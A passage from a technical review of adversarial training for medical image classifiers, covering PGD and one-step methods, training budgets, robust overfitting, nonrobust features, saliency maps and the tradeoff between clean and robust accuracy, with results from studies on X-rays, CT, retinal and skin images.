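If the inner attack misses the worst changes, the network learns to withstand only the changes that the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step FGSM. At large perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, did poorly on clean images, and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, FGSM is a reasonable training attack because the loss is often close enough to linear that it finds nearly the same images as PGD.

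Training against a strong attack can also prevent a small network from learning the task. The smallest digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. Rodriguez and colleagues advised hospitals that cannot defend their models to choose the smallest adequate network, but this may be bad advice for a hospital that plans to use adversarial training.

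### Mixing clean and altered images

Mixed adversarial training keeps some clean images in the training. If r is the ratio of clean images, the loss becomes

r × L(θ, x, y) + (1 − r) × L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss weights the loss on clean images by r and the loss on PGD-altered images by 1 − r, so r = 0 gives PGD adversarial training and r = 1 gives ordinary training. If the loss is 0.2 on clean images and 1.5 on altered ones, setting r to 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.85.

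Training can combine clean and attacked images by leaving a fraction r of each batch clean and attacking the rest, which saves attack time, or by using every image in both forms and weighting the two losses. The notation for the weights also varies between papers. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) leave the clean loss as it is and multiply the altered loss by λ, which corresponds to r = 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 3 puts a quarter of the weight on clean images.

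*Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the options on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images. The change to an image can have a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of at most 0.3. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three widely used networks taken together.

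| Training | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | Iterative FGSM, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Altered images only | 70.4 | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | 71.7 | 60.2 | 45.9 |

Mixing recovered 1.3 points of clean accuracy and gave up 3.0 points under PGD. Under iterative FGSM, a closely related attack that did more damage here, it gave up 8.1. Three smaller networks showed the same pattern, with 0.9 points gained and 3.1 and 4.4 lost. On this evidence mixing is a poor bargain for anyone who expects attacks, though it may suit a hospital that mostly worries about ordinary patients. (ARFL, a later method for mammograms among other images, starts from mixed training and tries to improve the exchange.)

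### Separate batch normalisation

Clean and altered images can also interfere with each other inside the network. Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which during training subtracts each filter's average output over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. When the network is in use, batch normalisation uses averages saved from training instead. If a filter averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.6 on altered ones, a shared saved average of 1.3 matches neither.

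Han and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet with two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for the original images and one for their PGD versions. All other weights were shared, and training minimised the sum of the two losses. The attack used ten steps and a budget of 0.005, a little over one grey level.

They compared this two-set design with ordinary training and with adversarial training that used a single set of layers. The single-set version had a considerably lower AUC than ordinary training on 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. The gap was smaller on 191,027 chest X-rays. The two-set design's AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

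The X-ray part of that finding is weaker than it sounds because the test set had only 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. A real loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. In their more convincing test, on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the two-set model performed nearly as well as the ordinary one but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

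Six radiologists also rated maps of the pixels that most affected each model's loss, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 with ordinary training, 2.20 with one set of layers and 2.69 with two.

The two sets of layers make two classifiers that share their filters, and when the model is in use, someone has to choose which one diagnoses each new image. If every image goes through the clean layers, an attacker can aim PGD at those layers, which were never trained on altered images. Using the other layers for every image loses the clean accuracy that the design was meant to preserve. Choosing correctly requires knowing whether an image has been altered, and a white-box attacker could try to fool any detector that made the choice. Dong and colleagues describe the method as improving robustness without reducing clean accuracy,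 but no single path through the network has been shown to do both.

### Choosing the training budget

Training with a larger perturbation budget usually makes a classifier more robust, but it then performs worse on clean images. Dong and colleagues trained their 14-disease chest X-ray model at two budgets, and the table gives the AUC under PGD in per cent.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
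|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.0 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| 1/255 | 23.3 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| 2/255 | 15.7 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| 4/255 | 14.0 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| 8/255 | 11.7 | 30.4 | 35.5 |

Training at 8/255 protected better than training at 4/255, even against the smaller attacks, but training at 4/255 gave the best clean AUC. Unusually, both defended models beat the undefended one on clean images. Dong and colleagues suggest that chest X-rays are so similar to each other that small perturbations act as useful extra training data.

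Training with too large a budget can make the defence ineffective. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment on 2,482 lung CT images, half of them from patients with COVID-19. The experiment used mixed training with equal weights and Euclidean budgets of 10, 20 and 30. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a 100-step PGD attack.

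| Training | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed, 10 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed, 20 | 95.3 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 3.0 |
| Mixed, 30 | 85.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 23.0 |

Doubling the training budget from 10 to 20 cut accuracy under the smallest attack from 92.3% to 25.5%. The model trained at 30 did better against an attack of 30 than against one of 5, so its measured accuracy at 30 overstates its worst-case accuracy. It had probably adapted to the changes that PGD makes at the training budget and remained vulnerable to smaller ones. Clean accuracy was higher at 20 than at 10, so it would not have revealed the failure at 20.

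Euclidean budgets are also hard to compare across images of different sizes, because the typical change per pixel is the budget divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used budgets of 2 for X-rays of 225 by 225 pixels, 0.3 for ultrasound images of 255 by 255 and 0.15 for mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024. If these are Euclidean lengths for greyscale images scaled from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly over the image is about 2.3 grey levels per pixel on the X-rays, 0.3 on the ultrasound images and 0.04 on the mammograms. An attack can concentrate its change on fewer pixels, but the mammogram attacker is still much weaker.

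For the X-rays and ultrasound images, the perturbation budget was set near the point where the undefended model began to fail. This ensures that the attacks are strong enough to require a defense, but a real attacker may use larger perturbations. The smallest perturbation a radiologist would notice is a better guide to the upper limit.

### A different budget for each image

A single budget treats all images alike, although some lie much closer than others to the boundary between diagnoses. Increasing-margin training, the method that the CT experiment was designed to test, estimates a separate budget for each image. Every estimate starts small. After each pass through the training set (an epoch), the method attacks each image within its current estimate:

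- If the network still classifies every step of the attack correctly, the estimate grows by a fixed amount.
- If the attack changes the diagnosis, ten rounds of binary search between the last correct image and the first wrong one locate the boundary. The new estimate is the average of the old one and the distance to the boundary. An estimate of 4 with a boundary at 3 becomes 3.5.

The network then trains on clean images and on altered images that lie on the boundary. Images that it already misclassifies stay unaltered. On the CT images, this method reached 91.3% accuracy on clean images, 83.3% under attacks with a budget of 5 and 57.0% under attacks with a budget of 10, about the same as mixed training with a well-chosen budget of 10. Its main advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of training budget. On CIFAR-10, raising its maximum budget from 1 to 2 lowered clean accuracy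 from 89.4% to 88.2%, while the same change in mixed training lowered it from 83.3% to 71.1%.

Li and colleagues adjust the budgets within each batch instead. They attack every image with the same budget ε and record how much its loss rises, ΔL. An image whose loss rises more than the batch average counts as fragile and gets a smaller budget, while the others get larger ones. The size of the adjustment is

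γ = ε × |ΔL − average ΔL| / average ΔL

Suppose ε is 0.3, the attack uses all of it, and the average rise is 1.0. An image with a rise of 1.5 then gets a budget of 0.15, and one with a rise of 0.6 gets 0.42. If the rise is more than twice the average, the formula gives a negative budget, so an implementation needs a lower limit. The method also adds a loss term meant to keep the predictions for the clean and altered versions of an image close.

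On the three widely used networks, the method reached 71.9% clean accuracy and 65.5% under PGD, both higher than training on altered images alone. The two methods tied at 54.0% under iterative FGSM. On the three smaller networks, the method raised accuracy under iterative FGSM from 49.2% to 54.8%. Because the method changes both the budgets and the loss, these results don't show how much the budgets contributed.

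Both methods use smaller perturbations on images near the decision boundary, which protects clean accuracy. But borderline cases are the best targets for attackers, so a study of per-image budgets should report accuracy on them separately.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training can also go on for too long. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on new images it peaks and then falls, sometimes while clean accuracy is still improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this robust overfitting in 2020. The network has in effect memorised how to resist attacks on the training images. Overfitting of this kind is probably more likely with small medical datasets, because robust learning generally needs more data than ordinary learning, as Han and colleagues note.

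The usual remedy is early stopping. After each epoch, the trainer attacks a set of validation images held out from training, and at the end keeps the weights with the highest adversarial accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% on clean validation images and 45% under attack after 40 epochs, then 83% and 38% after 100. Choosing by clean accuracy would keep the later, less robust weights. Using the test images to choose the weights would make the final result too optimistic.

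The best epoch is hard to identify with few validation images. The CT experiment had 60, so each image accounted for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, which is enough to hide a real decline. The developers of increasing-margin training report that their method has no significant problem with robust overfitting.

### What the attack costs

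Each PGD step requires a gradient, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with T attack steps should therefore take about T + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or about eight times as long with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used.

Dong and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown for classification. On the Messidor retinal photographs, an epoch took 16.2 seconds with ordinary training, 53.5 with PGD training and 56.0 with TRADES, which compares the predictions for clean and altered images. Ordinary training handled only about 59 photographs a second on a powerful graphics processor, so loading and preparing them probably took much of the time. For a network that outlines the lungs in X-rays, the time per epoch rose nearly elevenfold, from 14.4 seconds to 155.0.

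PGD training is practical on a small dataset. A hundred epochs on Messidor take 89 minutes with PGD, compared with 27 for ordinary training. But Han and colleagues' X-ray collection is about 200 times larger. At the same speed, each PGD epoch would take about three hours, and the 300 epochs they allowed would take 37 days. Trying several budgets would multiply that time.

### One-step training and its sudden collapse

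Training with a single attack step takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but it can fail abruptly. When it does, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs, often within one, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, looks like an improvement to anyone who monitors only FGSM accuracy.

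*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the fixed step size. If every altered image lies exactly one full step from its original, the network can lower the loss at that distance and leave it high at shorter distances, which PGD's smaller steps will reach. One collapsed network, trained at 8/255, was accurate under FGSM at 6/255 but not at 2/255. Random starting points help on some datasets by varying where the altered images land.

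SORA, their own one-step method, adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. If a step reduces the slope by a fifth, and the slope keeps falling at that rate, the loss will peak five steps from the start. SORA compares the slopes before and after its step and computes

step size = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

where v is a running average of the slope that remains after the step, as a fraction of the slope before it. When v is 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about ten grey levels. At a budget of 8/255, v has to exceed 0.68 before the step reaches its maximum. The later slopes come almost free from the calculation that updates the weights, although SORA can apply the result only to the next batch. It also draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the computed size, so that the altered images vary.

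The table compares SORA with three other one-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue. It gives accuracy in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 |
| N-FGSM (stronger random start) | 74.86 | 1.90 |
| AAER (penalises abnormal altered images) | 81.43 | 1.89 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 |

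The adaptive step accounts for most of SORA's gain in robustness. Without it, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.9%. Removing the random draw lowered accuracy under PGD only to 45.4%. SORA's accuracy is about ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the PGD figures somewhat overstate its robustness.

The comparison also favours SORA in one respect. Teymourian and colleagues tested each competing method with the best settings from earlier work, which were mostly chosen using everyday photographs. When they searched for better settings, they found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or ones that made the method much worse on other datasets. The second outcome would not matter to a hospital that trains one model for one task. Some other one-step methods, such as ELLE and MultiGrad, remained robust on the medical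 images but needed considerably more time or memory. For a dataset as small as Messidor, where full PGD training takes an hour and a half, there is little reason to risk a one-step method.

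## Robust and nonrobust features in medical images

In adversarial training, a network learns to ignore some detail that would have helped with diagnosis. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formally described such detail as patterns that predict the right answer but are faint enough for an attacker to reverse unnoticed.

### Three definitions

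Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any rule that turns an image into one number, such as a measure of how irregular a mole's outline is. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. The label y is +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one.

- A feature f is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ, where E is the average over all images.
- It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some positive γ, where δ is the worst change within the budget for each image.
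- It is useful but nonrobust if it passes the first test and the attacker can push the second average below zero.

Suppose the outline measure averages +0.6 for melanomas and −0.6 for harmless moles, so the first average is 0.6. An attacker would have to repaint the border to make a ragged outline look smooth, and skin and mole may differ there by 80 grey levels. A budget of four levels might shift the measure by only 0.1, which leaves 0.5, so the outline is robustly useful.

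Now suppose that melanomas also tend to have a faint checkerboard texture, and that harmless moles tend to have the same texture with its light and dark squares swapped. Its strength averages +0.5 grey levels in melanomas and −0.5 in harmless moles, with a variance of 1. The first average is 0.5, so the texture is nearly as useful as the outline. But an attacker with a budget of four grey levels can add the opposite checkerboard at full strength, which lowers the average to 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so the texture now strongly indicates the wrong diagnosis. With a budget of a tenth of a level, the average would fall only to 0.4, so whether a feature counts as robust depends on the budget.

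Ordinary training uses both robust and nonrobust features, because the loss on clean images depends only on how well they predict the label. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the nonrobust texture, because the attack changes it into evidence against the correct label.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs.

1. Train an ordinary network.
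2. For each training image, pick a target class and use PGD to make the network choose it.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". The perturbation is too small to change the dog's robust features, and if the targets are random, those features are almost useless for predicting the new label. The images labelled "cat" mainly share whatever PGD added. If PGD had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would learn quirks that real cats don't have and would do no better than chance in the test.

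On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the second network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. Some of this accuracy comes from robust features, because PGD also shifts them slightly towards the target, and a network can learn from a slight tendency that recurs in thousands of images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the same relabelled images using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5%.

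A second version of the experiment closes this loophole by giving each class a fixed target label, so that every dog, for example, is labeled "cat". A network that learned the shape of a dog from these labels would then call real dogs cats. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% on this version, below chance, while the full network that Ilyas and colleagues trained still reached 43.7%. Nonrobust features are therefore enough for fairly good accuracy, even when the robust features indicate the wrong class.

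The experiment also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks that pick up the same faint patterns share the same vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and those that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target version on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to alter every training image that the first network classified correctly. They avoided pretrained weights, which could have brought in features from other images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that common diagnoses didn't dominate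 the result.

Networks trained only on the mislabelled images did far better than chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Leakage of robust features could account for part of the PathMNIST figure. The X-ray result is more reliable because there are only two classes. A target that differs from the true class is then always the opposite class, which makes the experiment equivalent to the fixed-target version. Every X-ray with pneumonia is labeled "healthy" and every healthy X-ray is labeled "pneumonia", so robust features could only have lowered the score.

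### Networks that rely mostly on robust features

For the opposite test, Mouton and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images. The budget was again 4/255. The table gives the networks' balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Images | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colorectal tissue | 76.08 | 57.45 |
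| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| OctMNIST | Retinal cross-sections | 72.60 | 59.00 |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices of organs | 73.71 | 67.88 |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.75 | 64.79 |

Under the same attack, the networks with ordinary training and those trained on the mislabelled images misclassified almost every image. On clean images, ordinary training did better than TRADES by 2 to 12 points on every dataset, probably because of the nonrobust features. On PneumoniaMNIST, a network with only nonrobust features came within about two points of the TRADES network, so the faint patterns in those X-rays are almost as informative as the visible ones.

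The TRADES networks still rely partly on nonrobust features. The one for PathMNIST lost 19 points under AutoAttack, so a change of four grey levels could reverse many of its correct answers.

Mouton and colleagues then tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images damaged by blurring, noise, contrast changes, JPEG compression and the like. The table again gives balanced accuracy in per cent, for the two datasets they report figures for.

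| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, clean | OctMNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| TRADES | 76.08 | 45.78 | 72.60 | 60.90 |

OctMNIST has four classes, so the ordinary network did little better than guessing on its corrupted images. On these figures, the TRADES network would be more accurate overall if more than about 24% of a clinic's retinal scans were this badly degraded. For the tissue images, the threshold is about 37%. These rates of degradation are high for a well-run department, but far more plausible than a similar rate of attacks.

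The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where TRADES gave no advantage on corrupted X-rays and even the network with only nonrobust features did well on them. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive blur and noise, because accidental damage isn't designed to reverse it.

### Limits of the evidence

Mouton and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image. Shrinking averages away the finest textures, and attacks get stronger as the number of pixels grows, so the balance between robust and nonrobust features could be quite different in a full-size mammogram. They used only one convolutional architecture, WRN-16-8, and only classification tasks. They also tested a second perturbation budget, 8/255, at which the TRADES networks were slightly less accurate on clean images and the networks with only nonrobust features stayed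 well above chance.

The corruption results call for more caution because software made all of the damage and none of the networks had trained on images damaged in the same ways. Such training might have closed much of the gap with little extra effort. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training performed better under changed conditions when combined with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images). Han and colleagues tested a natural change, using X-rays from another institution. Adversarial training had no advantage on these images, and their network with one set of batch normalisation layers did worse than an ordinarily trained network.

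Researchers also dispute whether nonrobust features count as features at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on everyday images that contained only robust or only nonrobust features. Some networks learned from labels, while others learned without them, for example by filling in hidden patches of an image, and were then given a linear classifier. Li and colleagues divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, this ratio for nonrobust features was 0.645 when the network learned from labels, but only 0.074 with one of the label-free methods. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that nonrobust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They are no less dangerous in a medical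 classifier trained on labelled scans, but the results suggest that a different kind of training might avoid some of them.

Nonrobust features don't explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for altered images that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing any predictive pattern. This is compatible with the original theory. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that such bugs don't exist. They argue that fixing the bugs would leave the network vulnerable, because the useful nonrobust features would remain.

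### What gradients look like after adversarial training

A saliency map is a picture of a network's gradient, showing how steeply the score for a diagnosis, or the loss, changes as each pixel gets brighter. For an ordinary network, the map usually looks like static. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that after adversarial training the maps line up with visible features such as edges. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), the same happens in networks made robust by other means.

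The definitions of robust and nonrobust features suggest why adversarial training makes gradients easier to interpret. A network that relies on many faint patterns has large gradients all over the image, which together look like noise. Adversarial training shrinks those gradients, and what remains comes mostly from patterns large enough to see. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds that adversarially trained networks' gradients lie closer to the set of realistic images, so adding one to a scan produces something more like another scan and less like a scan with static.

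Medical images show the same effect. In an example from Mouton and colleagues, a robust network's map of a CT slice concentrates on the anatomy around the right kidney and barely changes under attack, while an ordinary network's map is close to noise and changes markedly. For skin lesions, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes sharper maps that highlight colour changes within the lesion, a common sign of melanoma.

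In the largest test with doctors, by Han and colleagues, adversarial training raised the radiologists' ratings for MRI scans, CT scans and X-rays. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 to 5, for 100 images of each type.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of layers | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

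The improvement was large, but the maps were still not very good. On the radiologists' scale, 2 means a "doubtful" link between the map and the disease and 3 means a definite but partial one, so even the best average fell short of a definite link. The six raters were also co-authors of the paper. They worked independently, but anyone who knew the hypothesis could easily have guessed which maps came from the ordinary network.

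### Retinal images that show what would change the diagnosis

A counterfactual image is a realistic version of a patient's scan, changed just enough for the classifier to give a different diagnosis. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) made such images for diabetic retinopathy, using classifiers trained on 46,921 retinal photographs.

Their method adds noise to a real photograph and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. At each step, the diffusion model keeps the picture looking like a retina, the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

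Changing photographs of healthy retinas using an ordinary classifier's gradient produced hardly noticeable lesions. Using the gradient of a classifier trained with TRADES produced clear lesions that resembled the small bulges and bleeds of real diabetic retinopathy. But this robust classifier had a balanced accuracy of 74.35%, compared with 80.67% for the ordinary one. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined the two by adjusting the robust classifier's gradient to stay within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient.

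Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated photograph out of sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether photographs showed retinopathy that needed referral. They judged 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones correctly. That test used only 20 images of each kind, and the generated ones were among those that had looked most real in the first test.

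The added lesions are good evidence that the robust classifier responds to visible signs of disease. The removed lesions are weaker evidence, because the diffusion model removed lesions from diseased photographs even when the ordinary classifier guided it. Some of the apparent medical knowledge therefore comes from the diffusion model rather than the classifier.

When the method generated "healthy" versions of retinal cross-sections from badly diseased eyes, it filled the cavities with normal-looking tissue but often left the retina abnormally thick. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use texture but not thickness, which ophthalmologists consider important.

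### Why a clean map can mislead

A robust feature predicts the label even after small changes to the image, but it need not have anything to do with the disease. For example, Han and colleagues mention networks that recognise a hospital department's tag on an X-ray. If intensive-care patients are usually the sickest, an intensive-care tag predicts illness, and changing pixels by four grey levels won't erase its bright white letters.

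Adversarial training may increase a network's reliance on spurious features, which accompany the answer but don't determine it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses linear models with both spurious features and core features, which do determine the answer. Suppose a model can either put a weight of 1 on a core feature or put 0.5 on it and 0.5 on a spurious feature that always agrees with it. An attacker with a Euclidean budget ε can move the first model's score by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the budget has to cover both features. Training against that attacker therefore favours splitting the weight.

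A per-pixel budget removes this advantage, since the attacker can change both features by the full budget at once. The exception is a spurious feature that varies over a larger range than the core one, such as a bright tag next to a faint shadow on the lung. If the spurious feature's range is three times as large, a weight of one third gives the same signal, and the attacker can move the score by only ε/3.

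Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 adversarially trained networks on everyday photographs and found that they relied on the background more than ordinary networks did. Nobody has shown the same for medical images, but the reasoning doesn't depend on what the images show.

A map that highlighted the tag itself would reveal the problem. More often the cue overlaps with the anatomy, and the map shows where a network is sensitive but not which feature it responds to there. On the knee scans, Han and colleagues' network with one set of layers often highlighted fluid in the joint, which can accompany a torn ligament but has many other causes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested three families of explanation methods on networks known to rely on a false cue. The methods revealed the cue only some of the time, even when they were tested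 for that specific cue.

A clean map isn't good evidence of robustness either. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) shows that training with a very small budget is enough to produce clear, meaningful-looking gradients in networks that remain easy to attack. The robust classifier for retinal photographs may be an example. It was trained with a Euclidean budget of 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that budget spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. The classifier's clear gradients may also come partly from its starting weights, which had already gone through adversarial training on everyday photographs.

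*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims that robust networks see as people do are based mostly on pictures like these. A more direct test is to change the suspected cue without changing the signs of disease, for instance by moving the tag from an intensive-care X-ray to a healthy patient's. If the diagnosis changes with the tag, the network is using the tag, even if its saliency map looks sensible.

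## Why adversarial accuracy usually costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because robust features don't carry enough information about the diagnosis, or because the training set is too small for the network to learn them well. Collecting more images would fix only the second problem.

### One reliable feature against ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al.) describes a simple model in which no amount of data removes the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy. Half the patients are ill (y = +1) and half are healthy (y = −1). One feature, x₁, equals y for 95% of patients and −y for the rest. Each of the other d features equals η × y plus random noise with a variance of 1, where η is small.

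With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right for 99.9% of patients.

An attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. A shift of 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so its sign is wrong for 99.9% of patients. The same shift moves x₁ only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a classifier that uses only the average and one that uses only x₁.

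| Shift per feature | Average of weak features | Reliable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 97.7 | 95 |
| 0.02 | 84.1 | 95 |
| 0.03 | 50.0 | 95 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | 95 |

The reliable feature is the better choice once the budget passes about 0.014. Below that, the weak features win even under attack.

Combining both kinds of feature doesn't help. Suppose a classifier is right for 99% of patients on clean data. The reliable feature, x₁, is misleading for 5% of patients, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least 80% of those cases. For the other 95%, x₁ is right, but an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can make the weak features look as if they came from the opposite diagnosis. The classifier then receives the same conflicting evidence, so it follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and is wrong. Its adversarial accuracy is therefore at most 20% of 95%,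 or 19%.

In general, if x₁ is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has an adversarial accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p). When p is 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% under attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% on both, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution.

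The model depends on several assumptions:

- The reliable feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could be perfect on both measures.
- The budget is at least twice η, so the attacker can fully reverse the weak features.
- The attacker can change each feature separately. In a real image the attacker changes pixels, and many features share the same pixels.
- The noise in the weak features is independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the average of all 10,000 would be right only 62% of the time, and x₁ would be the better choice even without an attack.

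The last assumption is the most doubtful for medical images, where neighbouring regions vary together. Still, Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits. Ordinary training on only the more strongly predictive features produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Mouton and colleagues' networks lost 2 to 12 points of clean accuracy when they relied mostly on robust features, which also fits the model.

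The main objection to the idea that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict is that people seem to have both. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that human vision is itself a classifier that imperceptible perturbations do not fool, so the conflict should disappear with unlimited data. This argument is convincing for photographs of cats and dogs, but in medicine it depends on where the labels come from. If doctors labelled the images by looking at them, a robust classifier could in principle match the labels. If the labels come from biopsies or patients' later outcomes, doctors looking at the images also make mistakes, and faint patterns may contain information that is missing from any visible sign.

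### Why robust learning needs more examples

Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, finding it can take far more data than finding one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves this for a model of the data in which each feature's average in ill patients is the negative of its average in healthy ones.

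For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging 1 in one group and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner has to work out which group has the higher average for each feature. The simplest method is to use one ill patient's feature values as the weights. About 42% of the weights then have the wrong sign, but their effects mostly cancel on a new patient, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

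An attacker who pushes every feature by 0.5 against the sign of its weight makes the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls to almost zero. If the learner averages nine patients instead of one, 27% of the signs are still wrong, but the weights are much less noisy and accuracy under the same attack is about 99%.

The number of examples needed for robustness in this model grows roughly as ε²√d, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning method can do much better. This result can't be used to estimate how many scans a hospital needs, because real features are neither independent nor equally informative. In a second model, where every feature is either black or white, rounding each feature before classifying it removes the need for extra data. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which partly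 explains why defences appear so effective on them. Scans depend on shades of grey, so rounding is unlikely to work for them.

### When adversarial training hurts clean accuracy for lack of data

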